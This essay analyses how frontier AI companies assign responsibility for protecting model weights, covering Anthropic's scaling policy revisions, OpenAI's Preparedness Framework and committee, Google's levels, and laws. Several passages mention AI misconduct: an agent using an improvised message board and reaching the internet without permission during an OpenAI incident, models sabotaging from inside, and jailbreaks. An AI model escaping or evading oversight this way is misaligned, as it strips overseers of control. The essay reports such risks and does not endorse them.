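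In OpenAI's story, Preparedness then asks the relevant teams which protections they recommend and writes a plan. The advisory group agrees with it, and the chair sends it to leadership, with copies of everything to the board. Leadership accepts both the score and the plan, and the board does not object. The chief executive could instead have waived the security measures, and only the board could have reversed that decision.

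The security team now has to meet the requirement. In the scenario, the advisory group works with Preparedness and Security to make sure the basic measures are in place, so safety staff have some part in checking them. Preparedness keeps testing the model until it is satisfied that the risk with safeguards is medium. Outside auditors confirm this before release, assuming OpenAI can find qualified ones.

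These final tests show whether a customer can still use the model to produce dangerous propaganda, not whether a foreign disinformation group can copy it. Nobody in the scenario tries to steal the weights or reports that a theft would fail. Under the framework's main text, the security team itself judges whether its protections would prevent a theft.

OpenAI promised to have the stronger security ready by the time a model reached high risk, but in this scenario the teams begin discussing what to do after the model has reached it. Unless the existing defenses were good enough, the weights would be too poorly protected while Preparedness wrote its plan and the chief executive considered it.

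OpenAI's second scenario avoids this. The Preparedness team discovers a better way of prompting models and forecasts that a model will reach critical risk for cyberattacks within six months, once it finishes training. It asks for an urgent review, and OpenAI agrees to halt that model's development until protections are ready. Six months is not long to rebuild servers, but the security team gets the warning before the dangerous model exists. A forecast from the safety staff may therefore help the CISO more than an accurate score after the model is trained.

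### Who had which role

The table shows who held each role over security under the two 2023 policies.

| Role | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the requirement | The policy set the standards, with advice from ARC Evals and the authors of RAND's report; capability tests triggered them | The framework set a general rule; Preparedness proposed the risk score, the advisory group assessed it and leadership decided |
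| Meeting it | No team named; in practice, mainly Clinton's | The security team |
| Judging whether the company had met it | Not clearly assigned; the Responsible Scaling Officer reported deficiencies | The security team, with a possible check by the advisory group |
| Waiving or changing it | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Leadership, though the board could reverse the decision |
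| If security was late | Training would pause | No stated consequence |

Anthropic's policy had the stronger consequence and made changes harder, but OpenAI's was clearer about who made day-to-day decisions. If someone had stolen a dangerous model in early 2024, it would have been fairly easy to establish who at OpenAI had judged the security adequate. At Anthropic, the CISO, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive could each reasonably have thought that another of them had made that judgment.

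### Google DeepMind's framework

Google DeepMind published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. RAND had published the first version of its security scale some months earlier, so Google DeepMind could describe its own security levels by comparison.

Level 0 was standard industry practice. Level 1, roughly SL3, limited access to the raw weights of the most valuable models. Level 2, between SL3 and SL4, let only the core research team access the weights on their own, with exceptions for business needs. Level 3, roughly SL4, required researchers who still had that access to work on hardened computers that kept detailed logs. At level 4, roughly SL5, almost no one could access the weights, even with a colleague's approval.

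These descriptions are more exact than anything in the two earlier policies, but the first version, from May 2024, didn't say which dangerous capability required which level. It therefore set no security requirement for any particular model. Google DeepMind aimed to have the framework working by early 2025, and it added recommended levels in February 2025.

If a model triggered a warning before the right protections were ready, Google DeepMind would pause further development or release, or introduce "additional protocols" to keep the model from reaching the dangerous level without adequate security. One such protocol was a more precise test, which can be a sensible response to a false alarm but also gives managers a way to continue when security is late.

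The framework assigns all of this to "we", without identifying who would judge whether security had reached level 2 or who could approve an exception for a business need. Such an exception is a kind of waiver that a manager could use repeatedly without changing the policy.

The framework's credits list eight people who developed it under the leadership of seven others, including Demis Hassabis and the safety leaders Anca Dragan, Helen King and Allan Dafoe. Vijay Bolina, then the company's CISO, appears among 26 further contributors. The document doesn't give job titles, so the list may include other security staff, and the details about hardware suggest that some helped. Four Flynn, Google DeepMind's next head of security, was among the leaders of the second version. The security chief probably became more important to the policy once it specified which models needed which protection.

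### Whether safety staff took over security

These policies can be read, with some justification, as safety staff taking ownership of security by writing it into their own rules. Before 2023, a safety researcher worried about theft could complain to a manager or write a memo. Under Anthropic's policy, the researcher's test results could halt training until security improved. Under OpenAI's, they could bring the issue to the chief executive and the board. The tests also affected the security team's priorities by identifying which models needed the most protection.

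Safety staff gained very little control over the security work, though. None of the three policies gave them control of the security budget, the right to hire or dismiss security engineers, or authority over the servers. OpenAI explicitly left the assessment to the security team. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer came closest to holding authority over both safety and security, but the job was to oversee a policy rather than run a department.

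The other interpretation fits better, at least for OpenAI, where safety staff wrote a condition for building or releasing dangerous models, and the security team had to meet it and decide whether it had done so. Anthropic's security team also had to meet such a condition, but who would decide whether it had done so remained open. That was also open at Google DeepMind, whose public framework didn't identify who would do the security work either.

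Safety staff wrote the part of the security requirements that says when a model is dangerous enough to need more protection. Security specialists chose most of the protections Anthropic then had to put in place. Much of this came from RAND's researchers and Pattern Labs, and Clinton's team had probably written about two-party control before the policy existed. Dividing the work by expertise was sensible, but it makes it harder to say who was at fault if the protections turned out to be too weak for the danger.

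The security requirements may also have helped the CISO. A security chief usually has to argue that a theft might happen and would be expensive. After September 2023, Clinton could tell Anthropic's researchers that they might not be allowed to train their next model without better security. This is probably a better argument for a larger budget than a warning about trade secrets, though its effect is hard to separate from the effects of the company's rapid growth and Clinton's direct access to Amodei.

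The arrangement would have been hardest on a safety researcher who didn't believe the security team. Suppose OpenAI's testers had rated the nerve-agent model as high, and the security team had then declared its controls sufficient. A tester who knew that copies of the weights were still on research servers could have told the advisory group. Its chair could have recommended a delay, but the chief executive could have refused immediately.

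## What happened when the security requirements fell due

The first requirement fell due on May 22, 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and could not rule out that the model needed ASL-3 protection. Anthropic announced that the required security was in place. Eight days earlier, it had changed its policy so that the standard no longer required protection against employees with access to the systems that handle model weights. The next requirement, protection against foreign states, never fell due, because Anthropic turned it into a recommendation for the whole industry in February 2026.

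OpenAI reached a similar point in July 2025 and published much less about its security. Google's security levels have remained recommendations.

### The rules before Claude Opus 4

Anthropic replaced its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy with version 2.0 in October 2024. The 2023 policy had listed particular security measures for ASL-3. The new one set the goal of being "highly protected" against most attempts to steal the company's model weights, and required staff to show how they had met it. Anthropic also published a separate list of planned controls, which it called non-binding, including research tools that work without direct access to the weights, fake weights as bait for intruders, and an Executive Risk Council to oversee the security program.

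The rewrite also specified who would judge the company's security, which the 2023 policy had left open. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), which took effect that March, staff write a Safeguards Report arguing that the company meets the standard. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make "the ultimate determination". They must share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead, and must reapprove the safeguards at least once a year.

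The CISO has no stated role in that decision. Anthropic promised to ask for feedback from internal teams that know the work, presumably including the security team, but the two decision-makers don't need the CISO's consent.

If the security wasn't ready, they could approve a temporary measure that gave the same assurance, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network built for that purpose. If no such measure was possible, Anthropic would delete the weights. The 2023 pledge to pause training until the security was ready still applied.

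### Why Anthropic activated ASL-3

Anthropic's previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had stayed below the relevant threshold, which a model reaches when it can significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But it had improved on some biological tasks. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company therefore decided to have stronger protections ready for its next top model, whether or not that model turned out to need them.

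Claude Opus 4 then did clearly better than its predecessor on several of the weapons tests, including tasks about acquiring viruses. Some outside testers reported that it behaved in a fundamentally different way from any model they had tried. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer and Responsible Scaling Officer, told TIME that Anthropic's modeling suggested a novice might be able to synthesize something like COVID. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 improved less, and Anthropic released it under ASL-2 the same day.

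Anthropic described the activation as a precaution because it had not determined that Opus 4 needed ASL-3. The danger was indeed uncertain, but the company's own policy required it to treat a model as having crossed the threshold unless it could show that the model was safely below it. So once the tests had failed to rule out the danger, Anthropic needed good security in order to release its best product.

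### What the security team had built

Anthropic reported more than 100 new security controls. The best known is two-party control, which the company had recommended to the industry in 2023. Employees who request access to the weights also have to log in with a physical key.

The most unusual control is a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Anthropic called the limit preliminary and hopes to lower it over time. Work on the limit already had a side benefit, because engineers had to find out where data was leaving the company's systems and why.

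Other controls let only approved software run on company laptops and require extra review of changes to sensitive code. Claude helps review the routine changes. Cloud companies that host the models must provide equivalent protections.

The policy set an expectation that 5 to 10% of employees would work on security or related tasks. In May 2025 the figure was 5.2%, just above the bottom of that range. Outside auditors had also reviewed an early design of the controls and suggested important improvements.

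Some work was unfinished, as Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps. Any large company has exceptions, but how much they matter depends on what they cover. For example, if a research team can still read the weights of the nerve-agent model without a second person's approval, two-party control doesn't protect that model from anyone on the team. Anthropic didn't publish how many exceptions remained or what they covered.

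Anthropic also didn't publish who had judged the controls sufficient. If the company followed its policy, Kaplan and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, made that judgment. The activation report uses "we" throughout, and its account of the decision doesn't mention Jason Clinton, then the CISO. He may well have agreed, and his team must have supplied most of the evidence.

### The changed footnote

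Anthropic's board presumably approved version 2.2 of the policy on May 14, eight days before the release, since the policy required its approval. Both the old and new versions listed "internal employees" among the people the ASL-3 standard had to stop, but version 2.2 changed the attached footnote, which listed exceptions.

Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* promised controls against "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an employee working for a skilled foreign intelligence service. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) promised controls only against "basic insider risk" and defined a basic insider as someone without access to systems that process model weights. Anyone who has such access, or can request temporary access, counts as a "sophisticated" insider and falls outside the standard.

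The word "sophisticated" is misleading here, because the definition depends on access, not skill. It classes a careless researcher who can request two hours on the weight servers as sophisticated and a highly skilled hacker in the finance department as basic.

| Who tries to steal the weights | Version 2.1 | Version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| An accountant with no access to weight systems | Covered | Covered |
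| A researcher with access, bribed by a criminal gang | Covered | Not covered |
| An engineer who can request temporary access and wants revenge | Covered | Not covered |
| An employee working for a highly skilled foreign intelligence service | Not covered | Not covered |

At least on paper, this seems to be more than the minor revision Anthropic called it. Version 2.2 excludes the people best placed to steal the weights. RAND's SL3, which the 2023 version of ASL-3 resembled, counts an employee with access among the attackers a company should stop.

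The change in practice was smaller, because two-party control was already in place and mainly guards against people with access. A bribed researcher would still have needed a second person to approve their request. But Anthropic no longer had to show that this control was good enough. If someone had found researchers approving each other's requests without reading them, that would have been a serious gap under version 2.1, but under version 2.2 the company could treat it as something to improve later.

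### Whether Anthropic lowered the bar to fit

Critics accused Anthropic of weakening the standard because it couldn't meet the old one. The main evidence is the timing. Anthropic had more than a year and a half after its first policy to decide which employees ASL-3 should cover, but it narrowed the list in the week before the standard first applied. The unresolved exceptions are also consistent with the accusation.

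The critics also suspected that Anthropic had broken its own security requirements. Anthropic must have tested Opus 4 before releasing it, probably for weeks. If it concluded before May 14 that it couldn't rule out the danger, the stricter footnote applied for a time and required security that would stop a bribed researcher. If it reached that conclusion later, it had at most eight days to judge its safeguards and launch. Anthropic has not published the date it reached that conclusion.

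Neither possibility proves a breach. The controls may have met the old standard but taken more money or effort than the company wanted to keep spending, or Anthropic may have held the weights on an isolated network for a few days, as the policy allowed. The company may also have realized in a late review that the old wording committed it to more than anyone had intended. But an outsider can't tell these cases apart from the one the critics feared.

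Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's changelog. It argued that the danger with weapons comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that a "universal jailbreak", a trick that reliably gets past a model's defenses, is more likely to lead to this than theft. It added that few employees could steal a model, so they don't change the risk much. The same standard also applies to a model that can do the work of a junior AI researcher. Anthropic argued that the main worry in that case is the model sabotaging the company from inside, which it could do without being stolen.

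The argument about weapons has some force, because a company with limited money should spend more of it on the more likely danger. Still, theft may deserve more attention than its probability alone suggests. Anthropic planned to repair its classifiers within days or weeks of learning about a new jailbreak, but it can't repair a stolen copy. One employee could also sell the model to a buyer who puts it online, where large numbers of people could get it.

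The argument about researcher-level models seems weaker. A rival or a foreign government would obviously want a model that speeds up AI research. ASL-3 also has to protect every model up to the next threshold, a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, and a model just below that threshold could be very valuable to a thief.

There is also a practical objection. The standard still covered criminal groups, which often get in by taking over an employee's account. On the servers, a gang using a researcher's stolen login looks much like the researcher. Anthropic had promised to stop such gangs, but it would have trouble doing so without controls that also hinder researchers, whom it had excluded from the threats it promised to stop.

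Perhaps the most awkward fact is that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who proposed the change as the policy provides, also judge whether the company meets the standard. If they doubted that the security team had done enough, they could delay their most important launch or ask the board to approve a narrower standard. The board had to consult the Trust and agree to any change, but the two executives had a strong reason to ask for one.

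Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4, the next level up, before it reached ASL-3. Obsolete also criticized the company for dropping that promise by the time Opus 4 came out. A spokesperson said the 2023 policy was outdated and cited the approval process in rejecting the idea that Anthropic could change its commitments at any time. Anthropic added that the current policy defined which capabilities would require ASL-4. The policy did not yet define the security that ASL-4 would involve, beyond protection against state-level attackers.

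### The argument about cloud companies

Six months later, the footnote mattered for people who don't work at Anthropic. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (Habryka, 2025) that the company was breaking its policy by running Claude in ordinary data centers owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

Habryka's argument starts from the policy's list of attackers, which includes corporate espionage teams. An executive at one of the three cloud companies could order such a team to take Claude's weights. The team could walk up to the machines and alter the access logs afterward. It is extremely hard to protect a computer's memory from someone who has the computer. Habryka concluded that Anthropic could not be highly protected against these companies, but he put the chance that any of them would consider an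 attempt worth the risk in the next year at only about 6%.

Clinton, by then deputy CISO, replied in the comments under a blog post half a year after the activation. He wrote that Anthropic extended its ASL-3 protections to every place where it ran its models, and that "we haven't made exceptions" for the cloud companies Habryka had named. He declined to discuss particular partners. This is the clearest statement by a security leader that the company was meeting its requirement.

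Clinton said in a shorter message, which Habryka summarized, that the May 14 change addressed the concern. Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the policy, made the same point at more length. He read the standard as excluding cloud company staff who have access to the machines, because they are sophisticated insiders. Habryka answered that almost anyone would take "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own people. He estimated that the exception covered 2,000 to 3,000 people on the broader reading, instead of 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorized access to the weights, and Habryka objected that the footnote was about access to the machines.

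Karnofsky's reading is possible, since security specialists often count contractors as insiders. But it's strange that a policy meant to show outsiders what a company will protect against left unclear whether contractors count. Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording, but that the dispute had also made him doubt whether the policy should include so much detail.

### From requirement to recommendation

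Anthropic replaced the whole policy on February 24, 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Anthropic kept the security it already had, but it moved the stronger security it had once required of itself for more dangerous models into its recommendations for all frontier developers.

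The two versions describe the dangers a little differently, but they match closely enough to compare.

| What the model can do | Security under version 2.2 | Anthropic's own plan under version 3.0 | Recommendation to all developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 | Keep the ASL-3 protections or improve them | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
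| Help expert teams make far worse weapons | ASL-4 expected, details to follow | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use | Roughly SL4 |
| Greatly speed up AI research | At least ASL-4, to stop theft by states | Ambitious security research and central logs of all critical development work | Roughly SL4, and protection against insiders with the highest access |

Anthropic's reason is that one company can't keep the world safe by itself. If a careful developer pauses to improve its security while the others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one loses its influence and ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

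Version 2.2 of the policy already had an exception for a similar situation. Anthropic could lower its requirements if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without similar protections, but it would have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Anthropic instead rewrote the policy, which let it drop the requirement before any model had triggered it.

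There is a reasonable case for the change. SL4 means resisting leading state agencies, and RAND's experts couldn't agree on what that would take. A company that promises SL4 by the time a certain model exists may have to stop for years, quietly reinterpret the promise or change it. Changing it openly is better than reinterpreting it. But the requirement was originally meant to make the company stop in this situation, and version 3.0 removes that pressure when it would have been greatest.

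The new policy still makes some conditional commitments. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it leads and that no competitor will soon build a similarly powerful model, it will delay development until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If every competitor that will soon build such a model has strong protections, Anthropic will match those protections. Anthropic admits that it often won't know enough about its competitors to tell whether either condition applies.

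Anthropic now recommends that developers of the most powerful models protect against malicious employees with the highest level of access, including the chief executive. In the 2025 footnote to version 2.2, it had excluded from the threats it must protect against a researcher who could request two hours on a server. The difference is odd but not a contradiction, because the newer position is only a recommendation and applies to more capable models. It suggests that Anthropic considers insiders a serious problem that it can't yet solve.

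### Roadmap goals and risk reports

Anthropic now sets out its plans for better security in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. It describes these plans as public goals against which it will grade itself, "not hard commitments". It will try not to lower a goal just because it has failed to reach it. The board, the Trust and all full-time employees can see the full version, and everyone else can see a redacted one.

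One early goal was to launch "moonshots", Anthropic's name for research projects on unusual ways to stop the best-resourced attackers. By April 2, 2026, Anthropic had reported launching them and had replaced the goal with more detailed ones. This is progress, but a company can launch a research project on time without knowing whether it will work. Under the old policy, promising research alone would not have met ASL-4.

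Anthropic also has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. For each model covered, it must describe its security measures, discuss how well they work, and explain any noteworthy departure from what it described last time. This makes each description a kind of commitment. For example, if Anthropic reports that every request for model weights needs two approvals, it has to keep to that or report the change.

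Staff with regular clearance can read the complete report, which may be the best part of the arrangement for security. An engineer who knows about a forgotten copy of the weights on a research server can check whether the company has claimed that no such copies exist. Most employees received only summaries of the old Safeguards Reports.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the final judgment. If they justify going ahead largely by arguing that other companies' models are just as dangerous, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report. Otherwise, they only have to share their decision with the board and the Trust. The reports also replaced the yearly re-approval of the ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic dropped that requirement three months before the first re-approval was due, by May 2026.

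The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this leaves almost no meaningful commitment about releasing models. Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety, he writes in his post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and "they decide what is a good argument." Anthropic partly concedes the point in the policy itself. It admits that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good argument, and says that outside bodies should eventually decide.

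The criticism applies less to the older protections, because Anthropic still promises to keep ASL-3 or something stronger, and outsiders know roughly what ASL-3 contains. It applies fully to SL4. If a model greatly speeds up AI research next year and Anthropic is still well short of SL4, it will have to disclose the shortfall publicly and explain why it is continuing, but it won't have to stop.

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by the summer. Version 3.1 stated explicitly that Anthropic remained free to pause whenever it thought that appropriate. By Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, the descriptions of the dangers had become more exact. The last row of the table now applies if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for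 reasons that probably include automated research. SL4 was still a recommendation, so the policy did not commit Anthropic to that level of security even if a model met the more exact description.

### OpenAI's first High model

OpenAI's second Preparedness Framework, of April 2025, requires security controls that meet a set standard once a model reaches High capability in an area such as biology. An appendix describes these controls in general terms, including limited access, layered defenses, checks on software suppliers, constant monitoring and independent audits. Most would suit any careful technology company, and OpenAI didn't tie them to any of RAND's security levels.

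The 2023 framework had left the security team to assess its own controls. Under the new framework, a report on a model's safeguards goes through the Safety Advisory Group to the chief executive or a delegate. This gives people outside the security team a clearer role in judging its work, but doesn't guarantee that they know enough to judge it. The head of security has no veto.

The requirement fell due in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI treated the system as High in biology and chemistry. Like Anthropic, it said this was a precaution and that it had no definite evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

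OpenAI published a lot about how it would stop users from getting dangerous answers, but little about how it would stop someone from stealing the model weights. A short passage on protecting the weights listed access controls, hardened systems, monitoring and limits on outgoing data. These measures are sensible, and Anthropic had chosen several of them too. But the passage doesn't show whether OpenAI's controls would stop a criminal gang or only an amateur, or who at the company decided they were enough. Neither Matt Knight nor Dane Stuckey, who were both leading security at the time, publicly stated that they agreed with that decision.

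OpenAI can also relax its requirements if a competitor releases a High-capability model without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its protections stronger than the competitor's. OpenAI's leadership would decide, and the board's Safety and Security Committee could reverse the decision. The exception resembles the one Anthropic had before 2026.

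The April 2025 framework has a stricter rule for models at the Critical level, which is above High. OpenAI would halt further development until it had worked out what security and safeguards such a model needs. In August 2026, OpenAI found that its next model's hacking abilities had reached a critical threshold, and it slowed development. It isn't clear whether OpenAI had written the missing security standard by then, had changed the rule, or did less than the rule required.

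### Google's level 2+

In February 2025, Google DeepMind recommended security roughly equivalent to RAND's SL2 for models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks, and to SL3 or SL4 for models that could greatly speed up AI research. It said the whole field should adopt these levels, and warned that its own adoption might depend on whether other companies did the same. Anthropic reached much the same position a year later.

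Google's security levels are recommendations, so they can't fall due as Anthropic's ASL-3 requirements did. If a Google model became dangerous before the security was ready, the company would have gone against its own advice without breaking a promise.

The April 2026 revision introduced a level called 2+ for models that people could seriously misuse. Judging by its name, 2+ lies between SL2 and SL3, which would make it an improvement on Google's earlier recommendation. Google already protects its other systems against foreign intelligence services, so its actual security may be well above the level it recommends.

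It is unclear whether Google has reached 2+. Its framework relies on tests of the company's security infrastructure but doesn't require the company to publish the results before release. The exception for matching other companies' security could also become circular. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each measure themselves against the other two, all three could count as adequate even if none could stop a serious thief.

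### Who held the four roles

The names in the table are those of the people who held the posts at the time.

| Role | Anthropic, May 2025 | Anthropic, 2026 | OpenAI, July 2025 | Google, since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the requirement | The policy; Amodei and Kaplan proposed changes | The same process, but SL4 is only a recommendation | The Preparedness Framework | The framework recommends 2+; Four Flynn, the head of security, helped lead earlier versions |
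| Meeting it | Mainly Clinton's team | Mainly the security team, under the technology chief | The security team | Flynn's team and central Google staff, presumably |
| Judging whether the company had met it | Amodei and Kaplan | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, through Risk Reports | Sam Altman or a delegate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Unclear |
| Waiving or changing it | The board, after consulting the Trust | The board, after consulting the Trust | Altman or a delegate; the board could reverse the decision | Unclear who can approve lower security |
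| Security leader's documented agreement | None at the time; Clinton defended compliance that November | Unclear | None published | Flynn signed the framework's 2025 announcement, which is not a judgment that Google had met it |

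## Who checks the security team: boards, auditors and law

At both OpenAI and Anthropic, the executives who judge whether security is good enough also decide when to release a model. Boards, outside reviewers and, more recently, the law provide some check on them. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the clearest power to stop a launch, but it depends on the company for information. Outside auditors examine security controls, mostly against general industry standards. Meeting those standards doesn't show whether a foreign intelligence service could steal the model weights.

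### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

When OpenAI's board created the committee in May 2024, four directors led it: Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and the chief executive, Sam Altman. Matt Knight, then the head of security, was also a member, along with the safety leaders. The committee had 90 days to review the company's safeguards and could only make recommendations to the full board.

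Knight could therefore tell the safety leaders and several directors about a problem at the same meeting. But Altman was there too, helping to review the company he ran, and few employees would want to criticize the chief executive in front of him.

That September the board turned it into an oversight committee of four directors, without Altman or the staff experts. Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The others were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the committee and the full board could now delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

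The change made the committee more independent, but the security chief no longer sat on it with the safety leaders. Instead, OpenAI promised "regular engagement" with representatives of the safety and security teams. The committee's first review also covered ordinary security work and led OpenAI to pursue tighter limits on employees' access to information and more staff for round-the-clock monitoring.

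### What the attorneys general secured

In October 2025 OpenAI reorganized its business as a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated public mission. OpenAI's nonprofit controls the corporation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the plan because they supervise charities, and each obtained commitments in return for not objecting.

Under the agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), the committee belongs to the nonprofit, not to the company it oversees. The nonprofit and the company had to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can require protections or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Its chair may attend every meeting of the company's board but can't be a member. On safety and security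 issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists nearly the same terms.

Kolter told the Associated Press that the agreements mostly confirmed powers the committee already had (O'Brien 2025). The main gain was therefore that OpenAI must now notify California before making any material change to the committee's authority. A San Francisco court can settle disputes about the agreement.

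The agreement doesn't define "safety and security", and some people use "security" to mean a model's resistance to trick prompts. Kolter listed the security of model weights among the committee's topics, so its remit probably covers their theft. The contract would settle the question, but OpenAI hasn't published it.

Halting a release also does little to prevent theft, because a thief can take the nerve-agent model from a research server months before launch. The committee's remit includes model development, so it could presumably require two-person approval for access during training. But the only drastic step the agreement mentions is stopping a release.

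### The committee in 2026

In May 2026 Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice. He said it had also caused delays by requesting more information before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers who opposed the restructuring, quotes this testimony as encouraging but notes that the public doesn't know when or why the delays happened. The delays may have had nothing to do with theft.

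The campaign's main worry is the committee's staffing. It found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help the committee oversee the company, though it has hired people to give out grants. The committee's members are part-time directors. If the CISO tells them that engineers can no longer download the weights, they may have no staff of their own to verify it.

On September 9, Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher behind much of the 2023 proposal for responsible scaling policies, announced that he was joining the committee. He is a director of the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, but only a non-voting observer on the company's board. His appointment gave OpenAI the second nonprofit-only director it had promised to appoint by late October. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, including OpenAI,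 was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He adds a lot of expertise on alignment and model testing, but corporate security is not his specialty.

### Whether joint oversight makes up for separate managers

Since the reported split of March 2026, Altman has been the only manager above both the security and safety teams. The committee also oversees both, but it isn't responsible for launching products. Suppose Saachi Jain, the interim head of Safety Systems, wants to limit access to the nerve-agent model to twenty people, but Greg Brockman, who runs products and infrastructure, won't assign engineers to build the necessary tools. The committee could refuse to approve the release until he does. On a decision that large, the committee can make up for the lack of a shared manager below Altman, and it may do better than one, since such a manager would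 also want the launch.

But the committee first has to hear about the dispute. Company leaders brief it on major releases, and they may settle the dispute beforehand or describe it as a minor delay. Smaller decisions, such as a two-week exemption for one research team, will probably never reach the committee, although it is through such decisions that a two-person rule gradually stops working.

*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's account of its models' escape that year, shows how information can get lost at lower levels of a company. In late May, an internal team saw an AI agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. According to the account, the people leading OpenAI's response to a related incident on July 5 did not know that the message board existed. The account doesn't identify those people's managers, so separate reporting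 lines may not be to blame. But if the warning didn't reach the people responding to the incident, it is unlikely to have reached part-time directors. The committee's publicly documented role came later, when OpenAI (2026) assigned it to oversee the review.

OpenAI has since promised clearer rules about when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond and who can stop a run. These rules may do more than the board can to connect the two teams day to day.

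Safety staff do see the committee as somewhere to take complaints. After OpenAI fired three safety staff, Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the committee and two other oversight groups. They argued that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. If they are right, the committee will hear less from the staff best placed to tell it when managers have left something out.

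### Anthropic's board, Trust and reviewers

Anthropic has no committee quite like OpenAI's. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risks are acceptable, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The other checks are employees' reports and outside reviews, both of which can cover security to some extent.

An employee who thinks Anthropic is violating its safety policy can anonymously notify the Responsible Scaling Officer or an executive who doesn't report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, the people who can receive it must include a board member. Anthropic must investigate the complaints and update the board quarterly on all of them, including those it couldn't substantiate. An engineer who finds a forbidden copy of the weights can therefore get the news to the board without relying on the CISO or the technology chief to pass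 it on.

This works only if the problem violates the policy. If Anthropic has stated that every request for the weights needs two approvals, an engineer can report that one team is skipping the second. But since protection against foreign intelligence services is now only a recommendation, an engineer who thinks spies could easily get in may have no violation to report.

Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to ask for an external review of any section of a Risk Report, including the security section alone, and it must approve the reviewers. Otherwise, Anthropic has to commission a full review only when a report both covers a model that can largely automate AI research and leaves important information out of its public version.

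The reviewers would probably see far more than the public does, because Anthropic promises to withhold only what it must for legal reasons. The policy requires them to have experience testing models for dangerous abilities, but doesn't require experience protecting servers. Anthropic can give different sections to different specialists, so it could choose to hire a security expert. Reviewers assess a written report, and the policy doesn't promise them access to the systems. They could therefore notice that Anthropic's argument about insiders is weak, but would be unlikely to find a forgotten copy of the weights.

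The review also normally starts after the two executives have approved the report. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report, and may later require this. About once a year, another outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether the protections work.

In July 2026 Anthropic also changed which employees can read its complete Risk Reports. It now promises the complete reports to at least 200 people and gives other staff with regular clearance a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic said some information was too sensitive to share so widely as the company grew. The change is reasonable, but if the redactions cover security, fewer engineers can check the company's description of its defenses against what they see at work.

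### What the law requires

Three sets of rules now cover both security and internal responsibility at frontier developers. None of them names a CISO.

| Rules | On security | On who is responsible | Named officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Set a goal that "specifies the threat actors" the company will protect against | "Clearly define responsibilities" at every level | No CISO; a chief risk officer or a vice president for the safety framework as examples |
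| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Describe "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" | Describe "internal governance practices" that put the company's safety framework into effect | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Duties modeled on California's | Duties modeled on California's | None; an earlier text required unnamed "senior personnel" |

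The EU's AI Act requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the most capable general-purpose models and their physical infrastructure. Companies can follow the voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. A company that signs the Code has to say which attackers it intends to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. The company chooses how ambitious this goal is, but regulators can then hold the company to it.

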